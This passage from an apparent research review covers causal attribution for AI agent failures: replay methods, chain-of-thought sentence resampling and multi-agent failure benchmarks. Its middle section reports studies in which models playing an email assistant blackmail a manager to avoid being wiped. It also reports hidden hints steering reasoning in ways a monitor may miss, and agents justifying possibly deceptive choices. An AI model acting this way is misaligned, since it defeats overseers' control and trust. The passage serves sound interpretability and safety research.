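All these methods assume that a replay starts from the situation the agent was in. That is difficult when the agent uses a model hosted by another company. These services process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the computer rounds numbers, so the same request can produce different text even at the least random setting. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same text and random seed, and none of the four comparisons matched the original reply. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its replies. The sample is small, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

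Saving a copy of the environment may not be enough either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, using tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five reruns always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all the differences disappeared. The program kept retrying failed calls, so its final results were always the same, and checking only those results would not have revealed the problem.

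This matters more for a same-chance counterfactual, which needs the original random numbers, than for fresh re-runs, which need only the right probabilities. The first set of copies would therefore have given wrong answers to a same-chance question. Shah's tool accordingly reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate in Shah's paper, and no equivalent measurement for CausalFlow or REFLECT. They want researchers to publish this rate before interpreting any replay.

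A changed history must also match the state of the world. If developers delete a past refund from the agent's messages but leave it in the shop's database, the agent may look up the order and find a refund that isn't in its history. Developers can learn little about the original run from the agent's response to this mismatch.

Real payments raise a more basic problem. Restoring a saved state doesn't reverse a refund, so re-running the payment step twenty times could pay the customer twenty times. Shah therefore uses mock tools and leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Canale and Soulis run everything in a simulation. Before each intervention, they repeat the recorded actions and check that every observation exactly matches the recorded one.

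Testing every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, even in a simulation. Twenty re-runs from each step of a 44-step run would take about 20,000 agent steps, if the new runs are as long as the old one. An exact Shapley calculation would need the failure rate for each of about 18 trillion combinations of held steps, so Shah samples orders of the steps within a fixed budget. CausalFlow's tasks are shorter. According to its published totals, a successful repair cost between 5 cents on MBPP and 51 cents on SealQA Hard, including the cost of the original runs.

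### When the agent never had a chance

Mock tools that always work also hide failures outside the agent. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that checks a payment, sees that it is still pending, waits, checks again and closes the case. The payment had gone through four minutes earlier, but the confirmation message was lost, so the customer paid and never receives the goods. A method that changes only the agent's actions can identify the decision to close the case as a cause, but not the lost message.

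To measure the consequences, Sharma planted the causes. He started with simulated payment cases that a policy handled correctly, added a known set of message faults and confirmed that money was lost. He also added harmless faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, a rule that always named the first faulty message scored 100 per cent, because there was nothing else to name. A final group contained losses due to the policy itself. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found the planted cause:

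| Planted cause | Cases | Changing agent actions only | Repairing one message at a time | Smallest joint repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one message fault | 169 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| two faults, harmful only together | 126 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| two faults, each enough alone | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| the agent's own policy | 180 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Repairing one message at a time fails in the third row for the same reason that the but-for test fails for the match and the lightning. The method in the last column looks for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removes the loss. Sharma calls this a minimal sufficient set, but "sufficient" here means that repairing the set avoids the loss, not that the set is enough to produce it. The set is therefore closer to a joint actual cause than to a minimal sufficient explanation. The method needed an average of 2.3 replays per case. A Shapley calculation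 was equally accurate and needed 280.1 replays, but it also showed how much each message contributed.

Sharma acknowledges that the zeros in the third column follow from the design, because a method with no variable for messages can't identify one as the cause. He also stresses that this column is not a test of Shah's tool or of CausalFlow. Shah's do_observation could replace "pending" with "settled" and show that the reply mattered, but it wouldn't reveal the lost message behind the reply. Shah's automatic search doesn't use that operation, so a developer would have to suspect the reply first.

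Faults can even reduce losses. One of Sharma's policies, which ships goods at the first sign of payment, lost slightly less money on balance with the faults than without them. Sometimes a fault dropped the message that would have made it ship too early.

Planted causes let researchers check an attribution against a known answer, but so far only in simple cases. Shah's evidence for accuracy comes from two synthetic models, the two-step test and a three-step model in which only the middle step matters. The refund case is a demonstration, with no independent check of the answer. Sharma's results all come from simulated payments handled by fixed programs, not by a language model. Redrawing such a program's action would give the same action again, so he forced it to take other actions from a list of seven. The methods with perfect scores also worked under favourable conditions, because they had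 a complete list of the message faults in each case and could replay the case exactly with any of them repaired.

CausalFlow, REFLECT and ReplayRCA use failures of real language models, but nobody planted the causes of those failures. A successful replay in these studies is evidence that a correction works. A stronger test would be to plant a misleading message or a faulty tool result in an otherwise successful run of a real language model and check whether the method finds it.

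## A model's written reasoning before it acts: which sentences change the action

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought, to find out why a model did something. It can run to hundreds of sentences. A model that writes "My primary goal is survival" and then threatens the manager who plans to shut it down might have made the same threat without writing that sentence, even though the sentence looks like a motive. To find out, researchers redraw single sentences, much as Shah redrew the refund agent's steps, and check whether the model still does the same thing.

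### Redrawing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the test on mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. That approach misses a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the answer stays wrong until the calculation is finished. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model reason to the end. For a sentence S, they do the following:

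1. Keep the text before S, delete S and everything after it, and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Let the model continue another 100 times with S left in place.
3. Discard the continuations without S that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs with S and with a different sentence.

For the comparison they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

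importance of S = Σ over answers a of p(a | different sentence) × ln[p(a | different sentence) / p(a | S)]

Suppose the model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. It gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time with S, and 40 per cent of the time with a different sentence in its place. The importance of S is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. The importance would be 0 if S made no difference to these percentages.

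The third step, the filter, matters because models often repeat the same thought in other words. Suppose 80 of the 100 replacements repeat the idea in S and lead to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other 20 say something else and succeed 30 per cent of the time. Without the filter, deleting S seems to lower the success rate only from 90 to 78 per cent, but with it the rate falls to 30 per cent. The filter therefore brings the method closer to the but-for test than letting the model try again.

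A separate program measures how similar two sentences are in meaning by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Bogdan and colleagues count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original falls below the median in their data, so half of all replacements automatically count as different. When the model nearly always writes the same thing, few replacements are different, and they warn that this makes the estimate unreliable.

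### Plans and second thoughts

They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, on ten problems that it solves between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences each, and another language model sorted the sentences into eight categories.

The answer depended most on sentences that set out a plan and sentences that express doubt or backtrack, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". Calculations made up about a third of the sentences but had less influence. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the most influence. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results on the same problems.

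In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not reveal this increase, because it has not yet done the conversion.

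Calculations score low because the plan usually determines them. Once the plan includes converting the number, the model does the same arithmetic in almost every continuation, just as the refund agent's payment call only carried out an earlier decision. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model didn't need the arithmetic.

### A threat and a stated motive

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) move from mathematics to decisions in *Thought Branches*. In their main scenario, adapted from a study by the AI company Anthropic, the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a firm's email. At 4:53 p.m., Alex reads that Kyle Johnson, the new technology chief, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe.

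Macar and colleagues used four open-weight models: two Qwen models, one Nvidia Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times. A language model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

Every category of sentence looked about equally important by the measure from *Thought Anchors*. Macar and colleagues attribute this to the model restating ideas after they are deleted. If we delete "Kyle's affair gives me leverage" from Alex's reasoning, Alex may write something similar a few lines later, because the emails are still in its context. The same problem arises with the assassin who would poison the water at his second opportunity if he didn't at his first.

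Deleting a sentence once can miss most of its effect, because the model may reintroduce the same idea later. Suppose that Alex blackmails someone in 80 per cent of continuations that contain the idea of leverage and in 10 per cent of those that don't. If the idea returns after nine in ten deletions, deleting it once lowers the rate only from 80 per cent to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 per cent.

### Deleting a sentence until it stays away

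Macar and colleagues measure how hard an idea is to remove with a score they call resilience:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from there.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add 1 to the score, delete that sentence too, and continue from its position.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a set number of rounds.

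Macar and colleagues then recalculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared. By this measure, plans had the largest effect on the outcome. Statements about self-preservation had almost none, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003, and were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds. Adding such statements to the reasoning barely changed the rate of blackmail. The researchers concluded that statements about self-preservation look more like rationalisations than causes.

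The high score for plans is less reliable than the low score for self-preservation. A model's next sentence depends only on the text so far, so selecting continuations by their next sentence is equivalent to setting that sentence. Selecting them by everything that follows also picks out runs that took another direction for other reasons. If no sentence in a run resembles "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair", the run is very unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the deleted sentence did. Part of the measured effect of plans therefore comes from the selection itself. The same selection would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements if they usually accompany blackmail, so it can't easily explain why their score is close to zero.

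The labels don't explain it either. Macar and colleagues' instructions classify any plan that stresses survival as self-preservation, so that category also contains some plans.

However, the result covers only sentences about survival, and the threat of being wiped could still influence the model without them. Every continuation begins with the emails about the wipe, and the instructions tell Alex to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Testing whether the threat has an effect would require removing the wipe from the emails and checking whether blackmail becomes rarer. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models, because the text may differ from the processes inside the network.

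The figures are also averages over many sentences and runs. In one particular run, a remark about survival might still have tipped the decision.

### Sentences written by hand

Researchers often test written reasoning by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues compared such handwritten sentences with ones the model itself produces at the same point. They sampled many continuations from that point and kept those whose next sentence expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail, whereas handwritten ones usually left the rate almost unchanged. Sentences copied from other models, or from other runs of the same model, changed the rate little more than handwritten ones did.

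They also looked at what happened in the few words after each insertion, here in the blackmail scenario and in mathematics problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
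| redrawn in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as redrawn ones, but they had much less effect on the final action, probably because the model returned to its earlier plan. In mathematics, handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an immediate effect, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context.

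Redrawn sentences also fit the argument better than handwritten ones. A typical redrawn sentence is "However, that's speculative", in reply to a specific idea about Kyle's passcode, while the handwritten ones are general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from this better fit and how much from the model having produced the words itself.

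Longer insertions can strongly influence a model's action even when the model did not write them. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test of 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, the original model followed it 81.75 per cent of the time. Training the model to compare actions reduced this to 28.25 per cent.

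*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar effect from transplanting reasoning between decisions. The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the first part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action, and made the model choose immediately. Across 396 pairs, the model gave the action that had originally followed the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted. It gave the action that had originally followed the prompt an average of 0.13 to 0.17.

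When a single odd sentence is inserted into a model's reasoning, the rest of the reasoning remains, and the model can correct for the sentence before it acts. Replacing the whole argument removes that remaining reasoning, and forcing an immediate choice prevents the correction. A weak response to one inserted sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model's reasoning has no influence on its actions.

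### Hints that never appear in the reasoning

Some causes of an answer never appear in the model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

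Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written with a hint in its prompt and copied the first sentence into a prompt without the hint. They let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had therefore influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. With a hint in the prompt, the model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often. Macar and colleagues call this gradual influence "nudged reasoning" and suggest that a monitor looking for one false sentence may not find any.

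The last part of the rise is to be expected, because they chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and its closing sentences would favour that answer anyway. It would be useful to compare this reasoning with reasoning from runs that had no hint but reached the same wrong answer.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) also found a gradual build-up in models that come to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The study covers more than 200,000 continuations from four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

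An applicant's name can influence a model's decision the way a hint does. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, varying only the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time, but resampling it had almost no effect because earlier sentences had already determined the decision. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the share of decisions to interview by up to 7.5 percentage points.

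The names changed how often such influential sentences appeared. In a separate statistical analysis, these differences in frequency accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap between Black women and white men, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Much of the influence of ethnicity and gender passes through the model's written reasons, even though it almost never writes down either one as a reason.

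### Does the reasoning matter if the hint is still there?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticise the measure used in *Thought Anchors* because it shows how far a sentence moves the distribution of answers but not in which direction. In the earlier numerical example, a sentence that lowered the success rate from 90 to 40 per cent would also get a positive score of 0.55. The measure can also rise when probability shifts between two irrelevant wrong answers. When nearly all replacements mean the same as the original sentence, the similarity filter leaves too few to compare.

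Du and colleagues instead use a step's advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

advantage of a step = P(original final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original final answer | text before the step)

They call a step consequential if it changes this probability by more than 0.1 in either direction, and they estimate the probability from 50 continuations after each step. In mathematics problems, about 2 per cent of steps were consequential for Qwen3-1.7B with extended reasoning off, and fewer were with it on. Expressions of doubt were again among the most influential steps in correct solutions. With extended reasoning on, calculations were also among the most influential, unlike in *Thought Anchors*.

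As with Shah's do_resample, a necessary step that the model would always write scores zero. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether a step changed what the model was likely to do, not whether the answer logically required it.

They also gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue to the answer. At least one consequential step appeared in 58 per cent of its responses without the cue, compared with 15 per cent with it. When given the cue, the model agreed with it 95 per cent of the time. This seems at first to contradict Macar and colleagues, who found that a hint works gradually through the reasoning.

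The two studies used different models, questions, and interventions. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt while they redrew each step, so the hint could produce the same answer whatever the step contained. Macar and colleagues removed the hint and kept the reasoning, which was then often enough by itself to produce the answer. If the hint and the reasoning are each sufficient, the answer is overdetermined, as in the example of the match and the lightning, and redrawing a sentence will show no effect while the hint is there.

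### Newer models and causes inside the network

Other researchers have found that much of a model's written reasoning has little effect on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the model's preferred answer after each step and found that it often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy. According to *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large and fairly recent open model, have almost no causal effect on its answer. Even steps in which a model appears to check its own work can have no effect.

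The text of a model's reasoning does not readily show which steps affect the final answer. In one solution that Du and colleagues examined, the model twice suspected an error. One suspicion changed nothing, and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to identify the consequential steps from the text. The best of these models scored about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the measurements allowed.

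The network's internal activity gives a better indication of which sentences matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They searched each correct solution for a small set of sentences from which the model still reached the right answer when the rest were deleted. Such a set resembles a minimal sufficient explanation. The sets averaged 18 to 31 per cent of the reasoning up to the point where the answer was settled.

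They then trained a classifier to recognise the important sentences from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier was right at least 80 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the text, was right at most 60 per cent. The labels came from a method that also uses signals inside the network, which may favour the classifier, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels. The activations evidently contain information about a sentence's role that is hard to find in its wording, but the classifier doesn't show why the model wrote the sentence.

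None of the studies that redraw sentences uses a leading closed model, probably because the method requires access to the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behaviour by AI agents, provides some evidence of what recent closed models omit from their stated reasons. It grades whether an agent's reasoning shows that it understood the situation and tried to justify its choice. When GPT-5.5, several versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved, their reasoning was more often partial than full. In one case, an agent defended its use of an old software interface as efficient and in line with policy, without acknowledging that the choice might be deceptive or unapproved. Redrawing its sentences could show whether those stated reasons affected the choice, but deleting sentences cannot test a cause that the agent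 never wrote down.

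## Failed tasks in teams of language-model agents: human labels, model judges and corrected actions

A team of language-model agents has to find which region had the highest infant formula sales in a company's data for the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, the web-browsing agent downloads a file with the wrong date. At step 6, another agent's code produces an error. The team eventually gives the wrong answer, "North". In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the log to a small language model, which attributed the failure to the code error. They attribute it to the file downloaded at step 2, although the problem with the file only became apparent at step 11.

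Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and the step to which a failure is due. In most methods, a model reads the log and names an agent and a step, without the team being run again as Shah did with the refund agent. Researchers then compare the model's answer with a human label, so the scores depend on what the labels mean.

### Labelling 184 failures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams on questions that require tools such as a web browser. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, and their runs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and have up to 130 steps. Only one agent acts at each step.

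Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent, one step and the reason for the failure, and marked any label they were unsure of. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and discussed these until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

Because the experts split the logs, these figures don't measure how often two of them would have chosen the same step independently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a similar procedure for another benchmark. It reports agreement before discussion as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

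### The earliest correction that works

Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the cause of a failure with a counterfactual. Take a mistake by agent i at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones. If the run then succeeds, the mistake is a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest decisive error:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t among those whose correction turns failure into success

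This is a but-for test with two additions. The alternative has to be a correct action, not just a different one, and if several mistakes pass the test, the failure is attributed to the first one.

Under this definition, a failure may have no root cause when the run contains two independent errors. Suppose a team has to add the prices of two products. One agent misreads the first price at step 2, and another misreads the second price at step 5. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the total wrong, so neither is a decisive error. As with the match and the lightning, Halpern's definition would count the two mistakes together as one cause.

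The result also depends on how one adjusts the later steps after correcting step 2:

| Later steps | Total | Root cause |
|---|---|---|
| the second price stays as the agent misread it | wrong | none |
| the second agent reads the price again | right only if it reads correctly this time | step 2 or none |
| every later action is correct | right | step 2 |

In the published definition, the later actions change "to ensure correctness", which suggests the last row. Under this reading, the two-error case always has a root cause, but a harmless mistake can also count as one. If an agent had made a harmless slip at step 1, correcting it would also mean correcting the actions at steps 2 and 5, so the slip would count as the earliest decisive error.

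AgenTracer uses the reading in the middle row. If the second agent misreads the price four times out of five, correcting step 2 makes one run in five succeed. Correcting step 5 never helps, because the first price is already wrong. The earlier mistake can therefore be blamed simply because the later agent gets another try.

The experts who labelled Who&When followed more practical guidelines. If several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the agent with the most serious one, and if no agent made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. Every run therefore has a label, but the label may not fit the formal definition. Because the experts worked from the logs, the labels also reflect their beliefs about what a correction would do.

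In other runs, any one of several corrections would help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe a task that requires finding a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator, which plans the work and instructs the other agents, gives its instructions at step 14. The web-browsing agent ignores the limit at step 16, and the failure becomes visible at step 19. Wang and colleagues find it unclear which of the two agents is responsible.

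If either a clearer instruction or a more careful search would have prevented the failure, both steps are but-for causes, and Who&When's definition selects step 14 because it came first. Shah's point-of-commitment rule, which selects the last chance to save the run, would select step 16. Choosing the earliest step makes sense for a developer who wants to stop errors from spreading, but it doesn't show that the orchestrator contributed more to the failure.

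### A correct action or another attempt

Replacing an action with a correct one shows whether better work at that step would have saved the run. Redrawing the action from the same agent, as Shah does, shows whether the agent was likely to do better. Suppose an agent misreads a table, the run fails as a result, and everything else would have gone well:

| How often the agent misreads such a table | Failure rate after redrawing | Failure rate after correcting |
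|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 95% | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 10% | 0 |

The correction gives the same result in both cases, but the developer needs to respond differently. In the first case, another attempt will almost certainly fail, so the agent needs better instructions, a better tool or a different model. In the second, the agent was unlucky, and a retry or a second reading may be enough.

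A correction can also make a step wrongly appear at fault if the correction contains information the agent could not have had, like the 100-digit code in the bomb example. Redrawing avoids this problem because every alternative is something the agent might really have done.

### Three ways to ask a judge

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the labelled agent and step:

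- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the most critical mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The following percentages are for GPT-4o, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the task:

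| Method | Agent, algorithm-built teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, algorithm-built teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

The best overall results were 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. These averages give both kinds of team equal weight, although algorithm-built teams produced more than twice as many runs as the other kind. On the algorithm-built teams' runs, the step-by-step judge scored 15.3 per cent when it didn't have the answer, which is worse than guessing.

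Reading the whole log at once helps the model identify the agent at fault, presumably because it can compare what all the agents did, but is less useful for finding the exact step in a long log. The step-by-step judge is better at finding the step but worse at identifying the agent, since it stops before it can see whether a later agent corrected the mistake. Using the all-at-once method to choose the agent and the step-by-step method to search that agent's steps raised step accuracy on Magentic-One's runs to 12.3 per cent, but used nearly nine times as much text as the all-at-once method. For logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

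Neither OpenAI's o1 nor DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models of the time, solved the problem, and the best step accuracy either achieved on Magentic-One's runs was 13.8 per cent. The judges were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error.

### AgenTracer: training on corrected runs

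Human labels are expensive, so AgenTracer produces over 2,000 labelled failures automatically. The runs come from six multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1 proposes a small correction at the first step, and the team continues from there. If the run still fails, the program tries the next step, and it labels the first step where a correction works as the error. For successful runs, the program corrupts an action and, if the run then fails, labels that action as the error.

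They used these examples to train AgenTracer-8B, a small language model that reads a log and names an agent and a step. During training, naming the right agent earns half the reward. The other half depends on how close the named step is to the labelled one:

step reward = exp(−(named step − labelled step)² / 2)

An answer one step off therefore gets 61 per cent of this half, and an answer two steps off gets 14 per cent.

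When it wasn't given the task's correct answer, AgenTracer-8B identified the labelled step in 37.3 per cent of Who&When's runs by algorithm-built teams and 20.7 per cent of its runs by Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model, scored 38.8 and 19.0 per cent. AgenTracer-8B had a clearer advantage in identifying the labelled agent, scoring about 64 per cent on both groups of runs, compared with about 50 for Claude. Feedback from AgenTracer-8B helped three existing systems improve by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent over repeated attempts.

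The corrected runs are real counterfactual tests, but the program's search can favour early steps. DeepSeek-R1 sees the correct solution when it proposes a correction, though it is instructed not to reveal all of it. The published procedure also continues the run only once after each correction and includes no placebo, so, as with CausalFlow, a step can get the label by luck. The program tests early steps first, so if a team succeeds one time in ten whatever the correction, one of the first five steps gets the label 41 per cent of the time.

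### Causal discovery and Shapley values

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover the causal structure from the logs with statistical methods. They rate each agent by

Shapley value × (simulated outcome if the agent had performed normally − actual outcome)

and count an agent as the bottleneck only if the simulated improvement is large enough. A second program ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure, the simulated benefit of correcting them and the program's confidence.

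The method builds its graph of agents by reversing the arrows that show how data flows, on the assumption that effects on performance run in the opposite direction. But in the paper's own example, one agent collects incomplete data and the next agent's analysis fails as a result, so the failure follows the data. The reversed arrows make more sense as a route for searching backwards from a symptom to its source. They seem to help with that search, since step accuracy on algorithm-built teams fell from 36.2 to 28.1 per cent without them.

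The full method found the labelled step in 36.2 per cent of these runs and 18.2 per cent of Magentic-One's. Ma and colleagues write that it beats the older judges on every measure, but their table shows one exception. The all-at-once judge identified the agent in 54.3 per cent of runs by algorithm-built teams, compared with 48.5 per cent for the full method. The methods may also have been tested on different runs. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of Who&When for testing, about 18 runs, yet their scores for the older judges are identical to those published for the whole benchmark.

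Their repair test is more convincing. For 50 failed runs, GPT-4o used the diagnosis to revise the work at the suspected step, and the team continued from there. The success rate was 37.8 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent after a random repair and 15.4 per cent with no repair. The diagnoses are therefore useful for repairs, whether or not they name the earliest decisive error.

### Following an error through the log

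Wang and colleagues' system, CHIEF, organises each log as a three-level graph of subtasks, agents and steps. It has a language model describe a good result for each subtask. It then searches backwards from the end for subtasks that fell short, and then for the agents and steps responsible. At each suspect step, it checks whether the error came from earlier data or instructions, and whether a later step corrected it.

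CHIEF found the labelled step in 52.0 per cent of runs by algorithm-built teams and 29.3 per cent of runs by Magentic-One. It had help from human-written example solutions, which it retrieves from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same two collections that Who&When's questions come from. If some of the examples closely resemble the test questions, these scores would overstate CHIEF's accuracy on new tasks.

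*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeFA, a method that also builds graphs but uses a language model to infer how each step used earlier ones. DeFA divides long logs into segments and processes one segment in full alongside summaries of the others. It lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and then uses the model to choose the decisive step.

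In one run, the web-browsing agent retrieves a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares it with a second ranking but overlooks *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team reports five films in common instead of six. The ranking retrieved at step 12 includes the missing film, so DeFA correctly attributes the failure to step 16.

With GLM-5.2, a recent model, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7 per cent of all runs in Who&When and the labelled agent in 72.3 per cent. With two other recent models, its step accuracy was 48.9 and 50.0 per cent. Deng and colleagues tested seven other methods with the same models, and the best reached 43.5 per cent.

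Newer models account for part of the progress since 2025. Plain binary search scored about 16 per cent with GPT-4o, counting every run equally, and 31.5 to 37.5 per cent in this comparison. With GLM-5.2, the all-at-once judge identified the right step in 17.9 per cent of runs and came within one step in 46.7 per cent. Some of these near misses may come from miscounting or from confusing an instruction with the action that followed it.

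### Learning from failures without step labels

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that uses failed runs in which the decisive step is not labelled. An open-weight model reads each step, and SOAP records the model's internal activity as a list of numbers. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so SOAP looks for patterns common to many steps and gives a high error score to steps that fit a selected range of these patterns poorly.

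The highest score often goes to a symptom. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 leads to an irrelevant page, and the later attempts to recover look worse than the click itself. SOAP therefore adds some of the later steps' scores to the steps they depend on:

final score = own score + γ × (weighted average of later steps' scores)

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and the weights come from how strongly the model attends to the earlier step when it reads the later ones. Suppose a wrong tool argument scores 1.0 and the final failed retry, the only later step that depends on it, scores 1.5. With γ = 0.5, the argument's score rises to 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is higher than the retry's. Attention reflects what the model drew on when it read the log, so the method does not test the counterfactual in which the argument was correct.

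With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP scored 47.6 per cent on algorithm-built teams and 34.5 per cent on Magentic-One. Its scores ranged from 23.2 to 61.8 per cent across the five groups of runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of each group to choose γ and other settings, so SOAP still needs some labels. They tested on half of each group, which is only about 29 runs for Magentic-One.

### The best scores, and who runs the counterfactual

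The table gives step accuracy on Who&When. The figures for all runs, except DeFA's, are averages weighted by the number of runs in each group.

| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Magentic-One | All runs | What happens to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step judge, without the answer | 15.3 | 8.8 | 13 | nothing |
| Ma and colleagues | 36.2 | 18.2 | 31 | a statistical model simulates it |
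| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | 37.3 | 20.7 | 32 | the team carries it out, but only to make training data |
| SOAP, without the answer | 47.6 | 34.5 | 43 | nothing |
| CHIEF | 52.0 | 29.3 | 45 | a language model judges it |
| DeFA | – | – | 52.7 | a language model imagines it |

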